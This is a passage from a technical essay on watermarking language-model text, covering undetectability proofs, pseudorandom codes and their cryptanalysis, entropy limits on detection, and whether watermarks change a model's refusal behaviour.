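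6. This contradicts step 1, so the supposed difference does not exist.

The same argument applies if the judge looks for false statements or needless refusals instead of harmful compliance. Because the definition allows adaptive queries, the tester could also be an automated jailbreaker that rewrites its prompt after every refusal and outputs 1 if it eventually succeeds. Its success rate can then differ only negligibly between the two models.

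The argument so far concerns the average over keys, but it can be extended to individual keys by repeating the request. Suppose a tester makes the same request twice and outputs 1 if both answers are harmful. For a watermark that keeps no record of earlier responses, this happens with probability hₖ² under key k. If no efficient tester has an advantage above ε, the average of hₖ is within ε of h and the average of hₖ² is within ε of h², so the variance of hₖ over keys is at most 3ε. By Chebyshev's inequality, hₖ differs from its average by δ or more for at most a fraction 3ε/δ² of keys.

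With ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ and δ = 1 percentage point, that share is about 3 in 100 trillion. A company worried about a particular toxin recipe therefore gets an assurance about the key it deploys, which single-response distortion-freeness could not provide.

The bound limits the absolute change in a rate, so it can be too loose to be useful for rare disasters. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion attempts, an ε of one in a million would still allow that rate to rise a thousandfold. The guarantee is useful for such events only if ε is far below one in a billion.

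Golowich and Moitra explicitly cite alignment as a reason to want undetectable watermarks. They argue that developers may add many technologies to a model to bring it closer to human values, and that each might degrade its performance a little, so the losses could add up. An undetectable watermark would add almost nothing to the total.

### The evaluator and the key

Step 2 holds for nearly all alignment testing. Reward models and AI judges are ordinary programs that run in seconds. Human graders are not formally algorithms, but we don't expect them to be able to break a cipher by reading chatbot transcripts.

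The condition that the evaluator must not use the key is also mild. Someone who has the key can run the detector and tell the two models apart, so the watermark is no longer undetectable to them. Christ, Gunn and Zamir point out that publishing the key still does not reduce the quality of the text, as long as the definition of quality does not depend on the key. For example, whether an answer helps someone build a weapon does not depend on the key. The condition would fail for a system whose behaviour depends on the detector, such as a moderation filter that treats watermarked text more leniently.

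### Waiting for entropy

Christ, Gunn and Zamir start from the interval method with two possible tokens, 0 and 1, to build an undetectable watermark. If the pseudorandom function takes only the bit's position as input, each position in a response gets a new number, but those numbers are the same in every response.

Each response therefore needs an identifier of its own, which the detector must be able to recover from the text. A counter would force the system to keep track of all its responses and the detector to try every value so far. A random identifier written into the text would change the text. Their solution is to use the beginning of the response as its identifier:

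1. Sample each bit with ordinary randomness, and add up −log₂ of the probability of each bit chosen. This running total is the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, store everything written so far as the identifier r.
3. From then on, choose bit i with the number that the pseudorandom function computes from r and i.

The detector does not know where r ends, so it tries every possible ending.

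Undetectability follows from how r is chosen. Up to the end of r, the watermarked model behaves exactly like the original. After that, the random numbers are fresh unless the same r has appeared before. A beginning with an empirical entropy of at least λ has a probability of at most 2^(−λ), so the chance that response t reuses an earlier r is at most (t − 1) × 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, the chance of any reuse among a trillion responses is about 2 in a quadrillion. Replacing truly random numbers with pseudorandom ones adds only a negligible error.

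A user cannot break the scheme's undetectability by asking for predictable text, because the watermark never starts if a response doesn't accumulate enough entropy. The detector cannot later identify such a response as the model's output, and the paper proves that every undetectable scheme must have a limitation of this kind.

This delay is good for alignment because the decision to refuse would usually come before the watermark starts. Qi and colleagues found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, put the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word, so with λ = 128, the first 128 words or so would come from ordinary sampling. A two-sentence refusal would therefore contain no watermark, and its probability would be exactly the original one under every key, whether or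 not the cryptography holds.

### Pseudorandom codes

Edits can break the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, because its detector needs an intact identifier. Christ and Gunn proposed a design that tolerates edits by using a pseudorandom error-correcting code. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string, the codeword, from which a decoder can recover the message even if some symbols change. If the code is also pseudorandom, no efficient test can tell its codewords from random strings without the key, however many codewords it is given.

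For each response, the system generates a new codeword and uses its bits in place of random ones. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) gives the rule for a single bit. If the model's probability of a 1 is p, and m is the smaller of p and 1 − p, the sampler outputs 1 with probability p + m when the codeword bit is 1 and p − m when it is 0. For p = 0.9, these probabilities are 1 and 0.8. A random codeword bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is 0.9.

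The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword. When p = 0.5, the output always matches the codeword bit, and when p = 0.9, it differs 40 percent of the time. The decoder treats these mismatches and any later edits as errors to correct.

This design gives every response a fresh codeword, and the decoder checks for a structure that all codewords share. It therefore needs no identifier, and the watermark can begin with the first word. This makes detection easier, but without the delay, the opening of a refusal is no longer protected unconditionally, and the watermark's neutrality there depends on the codewords being pseudorandom.

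In Christ and Gunn's construction, the secret structure is a set of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword whose bits would add up to an even number without noise. The encoder flips some bits at random, so not every check holds. The decoder counts the checks that hold, which is about half for a random string and noticeably more for a codeword.

### The hardness assumptions

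Nobody can currently prove that a function or code is pseudorandom without assuming that some computational problem is hard. The known undetectable schemes rely on quite different problems:

| Scheme | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | One-way functions exist |
| Christ and Gunn | Learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers with time 2^O(√n), or both this problem and planted XOR are hard for polynomial-time attackers |
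| Golowich and Moitra | Local weak pseudorandom functions exist |
| Wang and Shang | Sparse learning parity with noise is hard |
| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | The permuted codes conjecture |

Here n is the length of a codeword. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography needs such functions, so this is the safest assumption in the table. Learning parity with noise means finding a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits, when a fixed share of the sums are wrong. Cryptographers have studied this problem for a long time. In the planted XOR problem, an attacker must tell a random table of bits from one with a small hidden set of rows that XOR to zero. A local weak pseudorandom function's output looks random on random inputs, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

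Pseudorandom codes may need specialised assumptions. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, two recent papers show that no general-purpose method can build these codes from standard tools such as public-key encryption.

The earlier codes also shared a weakness. To survive errors, each relied on a hidden structure involving only about log n positions, which an attacker can find by trying all possibilities in about n^(log n) steps. That number grows faster than any polynomial, so the asymptotic proofs still hold, but it is much smaller than cryptographers like.

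The 2025 construction by Christ, Golowich and colleagues uses a Reed–Solomon code instead of hiding a small structure. Each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at n points. The key holder shuffles the positions with one secret permutation, relabels the symbols at each position with another secret permutation, and then replaces a fixed share of the symbols with random ones. Under the permuted codes conjecture, no efficient test can tell many such words from random strings.

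The evidence for the conjecture is respectable but recent. The conjecture follows from the "permuted puzzles" conjecture, which earlier work in cryptography used to let people search a database without revealing what they look up. There is also a proof that, for codes over a small alphabet, about log n codewords are statistically close to random. All three kinds of scrambling are necessary, since attacks exist whenever one is missing. If the conjecture is true in its stronger form, attacks need nearly exponential time.

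### "Negligible" at real sizes

A negligible quantity must become tiny as λ grows, but it can be large at the λ an operator uses. For example, 2^(−λ/100) is negligible, yet at λ = 128 it is still about 0.41. An asymptotic proof therefore does not give the ε required for the alignment argument. Cryptographers try to break a scheme to learn how secure it is at a particular size. Their usual target is 128-bit security, which means an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

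Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked Christ and Gunn's parity-check code in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* and found that practical versions miss this target. One of their attacks can detect a watermark in about 2²² (four million) operations, which a laptop completes almost at once. It starts from the public key, which lets outsiders create codewords, but an operator could keep that key private. Christ, Golowich and colleagues describe another attack that doesn't need the key. It applies to a robust image watermark whose parity checks each used only three positions, so an attacker can try all n³ combinations and see which fit the watermarked images.

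Liu and Sakzad tested the newer Reed–Solomon construction. Two different codewords can match in only a limited number of positions, while two random strings occasionally match in more. Noise reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, and the secret permutations don't change the number of matches. An attacker without the key can therefore look for the difference by comparing many pairs of responses, provided they know which parts of the text carry codeword bits.

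For 300-word responses from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, they calculated that the attack needs between 2²⁹ (about 540 million) and 2⁵⁸ responses, depending on the model and the amount of extra noise. Raising that number to 2¹²⁸ would require responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words with GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 with Llama-2-7B. They checked the formulas by running the attack on very short codes, where 500 to 1,000 responses were enough to detect the watermark almost perfectly. The attack does not refute the conjecture, because the number of responses it needs grows faster than any polynomial. But a better attack might need fewer, so these figures are only upper bounds on the scheme's security.

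A successful attack of this kind does not show that the watermark changed the model's alignment. Undetectability implies neutrality, but a detectable watermark can also be neutral. The attacks count parity checks or matching symbols, which have no obvious connection with whether an answer is harmful, and no safety benchmark compares half a billion responses pair by pair. A benchmark would therefore probably show no difference even where a cryptographer could find one, but this is a judgement about which tests people run, and the proof no longer supports it.

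### Whether the code matches the proof

The proofs describe an algorithm, and the software that people use can differ from it. Wang and colleagues found such a difference in how existing implementations of the parity-check code generate keys. Some of the keys have a visible statistical pattern that reveals the watermark. In the language-model version with parity checks on three or four positions, nearly every key had this weakness. They propose a revised procedure that makes weak keys much rarer.

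Small changes made for good reasons can also remove a condition that a proof needs. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues adapted the method of Christ, Gunn and Zamir by replacing the position i in the pseudorandom function's input with the preceding five or so tokens, because deleting a single word would otherwise shift every later position and disable the detector. The single-token proof still applies, but the inputs can now repeat within a response.

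Aaronson's Gumbel watermark has the same limitation. As Christ, Gunn and Zamir understood it, his scheme guarantees that nobody can tell the watermarked model from the original as long as no two outputs share a passage of a certain length. Wang and Shang accordingly classify it as detectable, as they do the schemes of Kirchenbauer et al. and Kuditipudi et al. SynthID-Text also hashes a short context window, and its published proofs cover one response or a stated number of responses. An operator who uses one of these schemes cannot use undetectability to show that the model still refuses what it refused before.

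## How entropy limits detection

The Gumbel watermark and tournament sampling can be detected only through choices between tokens. When the next token is certain, every key produces the same token, so that token provides no evidence of the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme therefore stays inactive until a response has enough entropy. An operator who needs reliable detection in short or predictable text may instead use a biased watermark and give up the guarantee about the model's probabilities. Operators have more reason to do this if an unbiased watermark needs a lot of text.

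### The Gumbel detector's score

The detector tests a text for the Gumbel watermark by recomputing each token's pseudorandom number r and adding up the scores −ln(1 − r). If the writer did not know the key, r is uniform between 0 and 1, so each score has an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

In watermarked text, each token has won the race behind the scheme. A token with probability p wins at time t = −ln(r)/p with density pe^(−t). Given that it wins, its time is therefore exponential with mean 1 whatever p is, and so

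P(r ≤ x) = x^(1/p)

If p = 1/m for a whole number m, this is the distribution of the largest of m uniform random numbers. The score is then the largest of m independent exponential waiting times. On average the first of these ends after 1/m, the next after a further 1/(m − 1), and the last after a further 1, so the average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This sum is the harmonic number H(m). Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, which describes a watermark that Meta built on the Gumbel scheme, derive the general result by integration. A chosen token of probability p has an average score of H(1/p), where

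H(z) = Σ (1/n − 1/(n + z)), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

extends the harmonic numbers to all positive z. A certain token scores H(1) = 1, the same as unmarked text. A token with a probability of 50 percent scores H(2) = 1.5, and one with 10 percent scores H(10), about 2.93.

Weighting these averages by how often each token is chosen gives the overall average for one step. With probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.9 × 1.07 + 0.1 × 2.93, or about 1.26, which exceeds the average for unmarked text by 0.26. Over T tokens, the excess grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to √T, so a typical watermarked text has a z-score of √T times the excess per token. The number of tokens needed to reach z = 4 is therefore 16 divided by the square of the excess per token.

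| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy (bits) | Excess score per token | Tokens for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 64 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.26 | about 250 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | about 6,900 |

These counts are optimistic, because the average watermarked text only just reaches the threshold at these lengths, and about half of them would still fall short. The threshold is also less strict here than for KGW, because the total score of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. At 64 tokens, a z-score of 4 would produce about 2 false alarms in 10,000 texts, while a bell curve predicts 3 in 100,000.

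The excess per token is between 0.645 and 1 times the entropy, computed with natural logarithms. The lower figure, π²/6 − 1, comes from a bound that Sander and colleagues credit to Aaronson and Kirchner. A text with half the entropy per token therefore has to be roughly four times as long for equally reliable detection.

### Measured losses in predictable text

Lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more predictable and, as expected from the arithmetic, makes watermarks harder to detect. He et al. tested three distortion-free watermarks on OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, which continued passages of web text. They set the detectors to flag 1 percent of human-written texts. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts that escaped detection, averaged over the three models. The first three columns of results use the best of several tests that add up scores. The last uses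 a chi-squared test, which compares the whole distribution of scores with the one expected in unmarked text.

| Watermark | Temperature 0.7, 200 tokens | Temperature 0.3, 200 tokens | Temperature 0.3, 400 tokens | Temperature 0.3, 400 tokens, chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.6 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| Inverse transform | 1.3 | 38.7 | 27.1 | 3.6 |
| Tournament (SynthID) | 2.8 | 58.8 | 44.4 | 10.4 |

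Much of the chi-squared test's apparent advantage on low-entropy text comes from repetition. At low temperatures these models repeat themselves, so the same context windows recur and produce the same scores. Removing the repeated scores brought the distribution-based tests back to about the level of the older ones. Repetitive unmarked text would also produce many identical scores and might trigger false alarms, but He and colleagues measured false alarms only on human writing, which repeats less. Sander and colleagues discard duplicates before testing for this reason.

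Operators often choose low temperatures for factual questions, customer service and code. Refusals are also short, which makes them harder to detect. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has about ten tokens, so it could not reach z = 4 even if each token were a choice between two equally likely options. Longer answers can also go undetected. Sander and colleagues watermarked 6,000 answers in five languages from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The answers averaged 150 tokens, and the detector found 63.3 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

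### Detectors that weight the tokens

In real text, most tokens are nearly certain and a few are open. Suppose one token in ten is a 50/50 choice and the rest are certain. The average excess is then 0.05, so a detector that adds up all the scores needs 6,400 tokens. If it could identify the open tokens and add up only their scores, it would need 64 of them, which is a text of 640 tokens. The certain tokens contain no signal, but their scores still vary, which makes the signal from the open tokens harder to detect.

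*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) applies this idea to green lists and weights each token by the model's entropy at that point. TextSeal does the same for the Gumbel scheme. A small auxiliary model estimates the entropy at every token, and the detector gives the most predictable token a weight of 0.1 and the least predictable a weight of 1. In tests with Qwen 3.5-27B, ordinary detection gave a median p-value of about 1 in 63,000. Weights from a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters lowered the median to 1 in 1.6 million, and weights from the 27-billion-parameter model itself lowered it to 1 in 160 million.

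For alignment, this is the best kind of improvement, because changing the detector cannot affect what the model writes. However, it slows detection and requires a second model. The estimates may also be poor when the detector does not know the prompt, since a sentence that is surprising on its own may be a near-certain answer to a particular question.

Another option is to change the score. Aaronson's test needs a number of tokens proportional to 1/H², where H now stands for the average entropy. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, replaces −ln(1 − r) with 1/√(1 − r), capped at a maximum. The new score gives far more weight to numbers very close to 1, because an improbable token is chosen only if its number is that high. If every token has the same lopsided distribution, such as 99/1, the required length becomes proportional to 1/H, apart from a logarithmic factor.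 No distortion-free scheme that marks tokens one at a time can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. But the new test can do worse than Aaronson's when a few open choices are scattered among predictable tokens, as they are in ordinary text. In brief trials on real language, Lattimore found it slightly worse.

### Limits for any distortion-free scheme

Better detectors can extract more of the signal but cannot create any. Kuditipudi and colleagues measure what is available by the watermark potential of a text. For a response of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

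α = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

The potential is 0 if every token is certain and approaches 1 if every token is improbable. It averaged 0.67 per token for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since Alpaca answered instructions while the other two continued news articles. Alpaca's watermarked responses had a median length of around 100 tokens, and only about a quarter of them were detectable at a significance level of 1 percent. Detection became dependable when the potential multiplied by the number of tokens exceeded roughly 60, which takes about 214 tokens at Alpaca's average of 0.28.

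Their lower bound holds for every distortion-free watermark, whatever its key looks like. In one version it applies to responses in which every token had a probability of at least one half:

P(missed watermark) + P(false alarm) ≥ average of e^(−1.39Tα)

where the average runs over all responses and counts any others as zero. Suppose a model makes 20 choices in a row, each between tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent. It picks the likely token every time with probability 0.99²⁰, about 82 percent, and the potential of that text is 0.01. The two error rates must then add up to at least 0.62. As the potential falls toward zero, the bound approaches 1, which a detector can achieve by ignoring the text and guessing.

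A sharper limit follows from the requirement that false alarms be rare for every text, whoever wrote it. Let Q(x) be the probability of response x and α₀ the permitted false-positive rate. The detector may flag x under at most a fraction α₀ of keys, because a person might have written the same words. The model therefore cannot produce x and have it flagged with a probability above α₀, nor above Q(x). Adding up what is left over gives the minimum miss rate:

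Σ max(Q(x) − α₀, 0)

*Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu et al., 2026) proves that the best possible distortion-free scheme achieves this value if its detector may make random decisions. In the example with 20 choices and α₀ = 1 percent, at least 81 percent of responses go undetected. Detecting 99 percent of responses would require at least 390 such choices with any distortion-free scheme, and about 10,000 with the Gumbel watermark and Aaronson's score.

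The formula implies that watermarks are especially hard to detect in stock refusals. If a model answers a dangerous request with exactly the same sentence 60 percent of the time, at least 59 percent of its responses to that request escape detection. A better key or a longer hash cannot help, because the detector's only evidence is the sentence.

### How far a key must move the responses

Detection also sets a minimum on how much the watermark changes the model under each key. For key k, let Dₖ be the set of responses that the detector flags. The true-positive rate is the average over keys of Pₖ(Dₖ), the probability that the watermarked model's response is in this set. The false-positive rate on the original model's responses is the average of P(Dₖ). The standard distance between two distributions, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to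 any one set. Since Dₖ is one such set,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ average over keys of distance(Pₖ, P)

A detector that catches 99 percent of watermarked responses with 1 percent false positives needs an average distance of at least 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, between the watermarked and original models' response distributions. This applies to both biased and unbiased watermarks. With a single fixed key, the response distribution of a reliably watermarked model barely overlaps with the original's.

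A large distance between the output distributions of the watermarked and original models need not mean that alignment has changed, because the distance counts every difference in wording. Suppose a model refuses a request 90 percent of the time, using a million equally likely wordings, and complies 10 percent of the time, using another million. The key selects 1 percent of the refusals and 1 percent of the compliant answers, and the watermarked model uses only those, each a hundred times as often as before. A detector that flags exactly the selected wordings will flag every watermarked response and 1 percent of the original model's responses, so the distance is 0.99. The watermarked model still refuses exactly 90 percent of the time under every key.

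Flagged responses and refusals are different sets, so a large change in the probability that a response is flagged neither requires nor rules out a change in the probability that the model refuses. Under the plain Gumbel watermark, a single key can turn a 90 percent refusal rate into either 0 or 100 percent. How much a key changes the refusal rate depends on whether the scheme takes its signal from the decision to refuse or from the wording that follows.

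That decision supplies very little of the signal. A text of 250 tokens, each a 90/10 choice, has a total excess score of about 64. If the operator sampled the first five tokens without the watermark, the total would fall by 2 percent. Like the delay in Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, this would keep the key from influencing the tokens on which safety training mainly acts. Detection would not require knowing where the response began, because unmarked tokens add only a little noise. A designer could thus protect much of the model's refusal behaviour while barely weakening detection in long text. Detection would weaken more in short text, where the first five tokens make up more of the total.

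### Trading neutrality for detection

A designer who uses a distortion-free watermark can do little to make short refusals, facts or code reliably detectable except lengthen the text. A biased watermark can instead create a signal by choosing improbable tokens more often than the model would.

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent. If half of a large vocabulary is green, KGW colours the two tokens almost independently, so about half the time they have the same colour and the green list has no effect on the choice. With δ = 2, reaching z = 4 takes about 13,800 such tokens, twice as many as the Gumbel watermark needs. Raising δ to 4 cuts this to about 510, but it also distorts the choice more. The rare token's average probability rises from 1 percent to 2.3 percent at δ = 2 and to 9.4 percent at δ = 4.

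If the likely token begins a refusal and the rare one begins a harmful answer, the stronger setting makes harmful answers about nine times as common, averaged over keys. A moderate bias would harm alignment here without improving detection.

In other cases, a moderate bias helps detection. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared KGW at δ = 2, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, with their own distortion-free schemes. On the two models that continued news articles, their stronger scheme needed slightly less text than KGW. On Alpaca's less varied responses, KGW was clearly better. They attribute most of its lead to the distortion, which made the responses less predictable and so gave them noticeably higher watermark potential than the model's usual ones.

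The formula for the minimum miss rate also shows how much the response distribution must change to lower that minimum. If the operator allows the distribution to move by a total variation distance d on average over keys, the minimum falls by at most d. In the example of the stock refusal, lowering it from 59 to 29 percent requires d = 0.3. The model could use the stock sentence 30 percent of the time instead of 60 and replace it with other refusals, which would leave the refusal rate unchanged. It could also replace it with harmful answers for the same d, because the formula does not depend on what the responses mean.

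Some biased schemes limit the damage by acting only where the model is uncertain. SWEET, a method for code, adds δ only at tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and MorphMark weakens the bias when the green tokens have little probability. A threshold would leave a 99/1 choice unchanged, so it would protect the refusals the model makes almost every time. It would still shift replies to borderline requests, where the first token is uncertain.

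The European rules reduce this pressure considerably because they don't require a watermark in source code or in passages of up to 200 tokens. A provider can therefore comply even if a one-sentence refusal is effectively undetectable. The hardest remaining case is a long factual answer generated at a low temperature, where 200 tokens may contain very few choices.

### Getting more signal from the same entropy

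Several papers from 2026 try to improve detection while keeping each token's average probability. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, study watermarks with several layers, such as the rounds of a SynthID tournament. In one round, the winning token has a score of 1 with probability

3/4 − (1/4) Σ p(x)²

If the two candidates are the same token, it has a score of 1 half of the time, and if they differ, at least one has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time. The selected token therefore has a score of 1 in 62.5 percent of cases for a 50/50 choice, 54.5 percent for 90/10 and 50.5 percent for 99/1, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

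Each round also reduces the entropy available to later rounds. The possible distributions after a round average to the one before it, and because entropy is concave, their average entropy cannot be higher. Starting from a 50/50 choice, the expected figure falls to 60.9 percent in the second round.

Chen and colleagues therefore weaken each round by mixing 80 percent of its output with 20 percent of its input. A match that would have moved a token from 90 to either 99 or 81 percent then moves it to 97.2 or 82.8 percent. The average stays at 90 percent, so the scheme is still distortion-free for a single token. They measured detection with 30 rounds at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent:

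| Model | Text length | Full-strength rounds | Weakened rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 150 tokens | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 250 tokens | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 150 tokens | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 250 tokens | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The gain is useful but much smaller than the effect of another 100 tokens. Weakening the rounds also does not reduce the whole watermark's distortion under a fixed key. At 150 tokens on the Llama model, the distance inequality requires an average distance of at least 0.750 with full-strength rounds and 0.796 with weakened ones.

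A scheme can also vary the number of rounds instead of changing every round. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents LUNA, a system that does this by estimating from grammar how open the next choice is. LUNA learns from a large body of text how predictable the next part of speech is after each sequence of parts of speech. It then runs 5, 15 or 30 tournament rounds, with more rounds where the grammar allows more options. The detector can compute the same schedule with a part-of-speech tagger, so it doesn't need a language model. The proof for a single token still holds because the preceding text fixes the number of rounds before the token is drawn.

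LUNA had an average AUROC of 0.9959 in tests across six languages and two kinds of text, using models of at most 3 billion parameters. This means that a random watermarked text scored higher than a random unmarked one 99.59 percent of the time. LUNA shifted the median perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, by 0.045 on average, less than any of the eight methods it was compared with. The shift may be small partly because fewer rounds change the token probabilities less under a fixed key.

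However, grammar is only a rough guide to entropy. After "a quiet", the next word is almost certainly a noun, so LUNA runs few rounds, but the noun could be "street", "evening" or "child". In a stock refusal, the parts of speech may seem hard to predict even though every word is effectively fixed. An AUROC close to 1 is also a poor measure of how many texts a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower, where a provider would want to operate.

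### The cost of a longer message

Some providers may want the watermark to identify the model version or the user, which takes several bits. With m possible messages, He and colleagues replace α₀ in the minimum miss rate with α₀/m, because the allowance for false alarms is split among all the messages. They assume that nobody can read the message from the text without the key.

Suppose a model has N equally likely ways to word a response, and the permitted false-positive rate is 1 percent. A watermark that only marks the text as machine-written can avoid misses if N is at least 100, which is 6.6 bits of entropy. Adding a ten-bit identifier raises the requirement to 102,400 wordings, or 16.6 bits, because each extra bit of message requires another bit of entropy.

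For very long texts, a distortion-free watermark can provably carry at most as many bits per token as the model has entropy per token. A hundred 90/10 choices between two tokens can therefore carry at most about 47 bits, and a hundred 99/1 choices at most about 8. These limits are for ideal schemes, and practical ones need more text. A provider that wants to trace individual users through short answers would therefore have a stronger incentive to use a biased watermark than one that only has to mark text as artificial.

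## What happens when keys and contexts repeat

The proofs for single tokens assume fresh random numbers at every step. A deployed watermark computes its numbers from the key and a few preceding tokens, so when both repeat, the numbers repeat too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, call this a key collision. Collisions link choices that an ordinary sampler would make independently. Under the operator's single key, an accidental preference can then recur in thousands of responses.

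### Where collisions occur

Within a single response, collisions come from repeated phrases. Suppose the context window is one token long and the model has just written "very". If the Gumbel watermark picks "very" again, the next window is the same and so are the random numbers. The sampler then keeps picking "very" until the model's probabilities change enough to produce a different word. An ordinary sampler would eventually draw a different word. Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeated windows can trap a text in such a loop.

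Collisions also occur when a user sends the same prompt twice. Under the Gumbel watermark, the first token is then the same both times. This makes the window for the second token the same, so the second token also repeats, and so on to the end of the response. Tournament sampling with few rounds leaves some ordinary randomness, so the two responses can diverge, after which their windows differ.

Finally, unrelated prompts can lead to the same window, because it holds only a few tokens. Two replies that have reached "I'm sorry, but I" use the same random numbers for the next word, even if one user asked about explosives and the other about tax returns. Refusals are especially prone to this because they contain many stock phrases.

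### Why operators cannot rule out collisions

Wu and colleagues compare three ways of producing random numbers from one secret key and count how many different seeds each can supply:

| Scheme | What the seed depends on | Number of different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | The preceding n tokens | Vocabulary size to the power n |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | The position in the response | Length of the longest response, typically 10⁴ to 10⁶ |
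| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The place in a stored list | Length of the list |

The numbers of possible keys and contexts are finite, so with enough use both will repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a four-token window, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible windows. That figure greatly overstates the protection against repeats, because nearly all of these windows are gibberish and the common ones recur often in real text.

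More keys would supply more seeds, but the detector would have to test each text against every key. If one test wrongly flags a fraction p₀ of unmarked texts, the chance that at least one of M independent tests does so is

1 − (1 − p₀)^M

With p₀ = 1 percent and 100 keys, this is 63 percent. As the number of keys M grows, the detector eventually flags everything. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must be limited and that collisions are therefore inevitable under existing schemes.

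The formula assumes a fixed detection threshold, but an operator could raise it. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of z = 4 with one key gives the same false-positive rate as about 5.4 with a thousand keys and 6.5 with a million. The required text length grows with the square of the threshold, so a million keys would need about 2.7 times as much text as one key. The detector would also have to run a million tests on every passage, which is the greater obstacle.

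The table also makes Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme look worse than it is, because it covers only a simplified version. The full version also uses each response's opening as an identifier, so collisions, though possible, are too unlikely to matter.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove that no detectable watermark with a fixed key preserves the joint distribution of repeated responses to one prompt. The variance argument against exact two-response guarantees already implied this for schemes without memory, but this proof also shows how quickly the difference grows. The proof starts from a key k under which the distribution over responses, Pₖ, differs from the original model's distribution, P. Such a key must exist if the watermark is detectable.

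Repetition then amplifies the difference. The proof measures how much two distributions overlap by their Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC(P, Pₖ) = Σ √(P(y) Pₖ(y))

which is 1 if they are identical and smaller otherwise. The probability of m independent responses is the product of their separate probabilities. The square roots multiply in the same way, so the coefficient for m responses is BC(P, Pₖ)^m. Since total variation distance is always at least 1 minus the coefficient, the distance between the two joint distributions is at least

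1 − BC(P, Pₖ)^m

The lower bound on the distance approaches 1, the maximum, as the number of responses m grows. Suppose the original model refuses a request 90 percent of the time and a watermark key raises the rate to 99 percent. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is √(0.9 × 0.99) + √(0.1 × 0.01), or about 0.976. The distance is then at least 0.22 for 10 responses and 0.92 for 100.

The theorem does not limit the tester's knowledge or computing power, so it applies even to undetectable watermarks. It also applies if the key changes the wording of refusals but not their frequency. Like the variance argument, it does not cover a system that remembers earlier responses.

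Wu and colleagues also measured the drift on Romanian-to-English translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. In one test, they generated a single response to each of 1,000 prompts. In another, they generated 1,000 responses to each of 10 prompts and took the absolute difference between each prompt's average score and the original model's.

| Watermark | BLEU over 1,000 prompts | Average gap per prompt |
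|---|---|---|
| None | 20.17 | 0.12 |
| γ-reweight | 20.55 | 1.90 |
| SynthID-Text | 20.41 | 2.53 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 17.94 | 2.00 |

Comparing the original model with itself gives a gap of 0.12. SynthID-Text barely changed the average score over many prompts, but it changed the scores on individual prompts more than KGW did. It raised some scores and lowered others, so the changes cancelled out, while KGW mostly lowered scores. Ten prompts are too few to rank the schemes by their gaps, but the difference from the original model is large.

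The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues has a similar test with 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gap in BLEU between Gumbel-watermarked and ordinary responses was 5.64, which is 7.3 times the gap of 0.77 between two sets of ordinary responses. For four other scores, the ratio was between 6.2 and 7.5. If the key makes all 100 responses to a prompt identical, they contain no more information than one response, and the expected ratio is √(1.01/0.02), or about 7.1. A complete loss of variety would therefore produce gaps of about the measured size, without any further loss of quality.

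Losing variety also causes problems. A user who dislikes an answer and asks for another may get the same one again, and a system that generates several candidates to pick the best gets identical ones. Safety testers learn nothing from repeating a prompt if the key fixes the response, so they would need to vary the prompt or the key.

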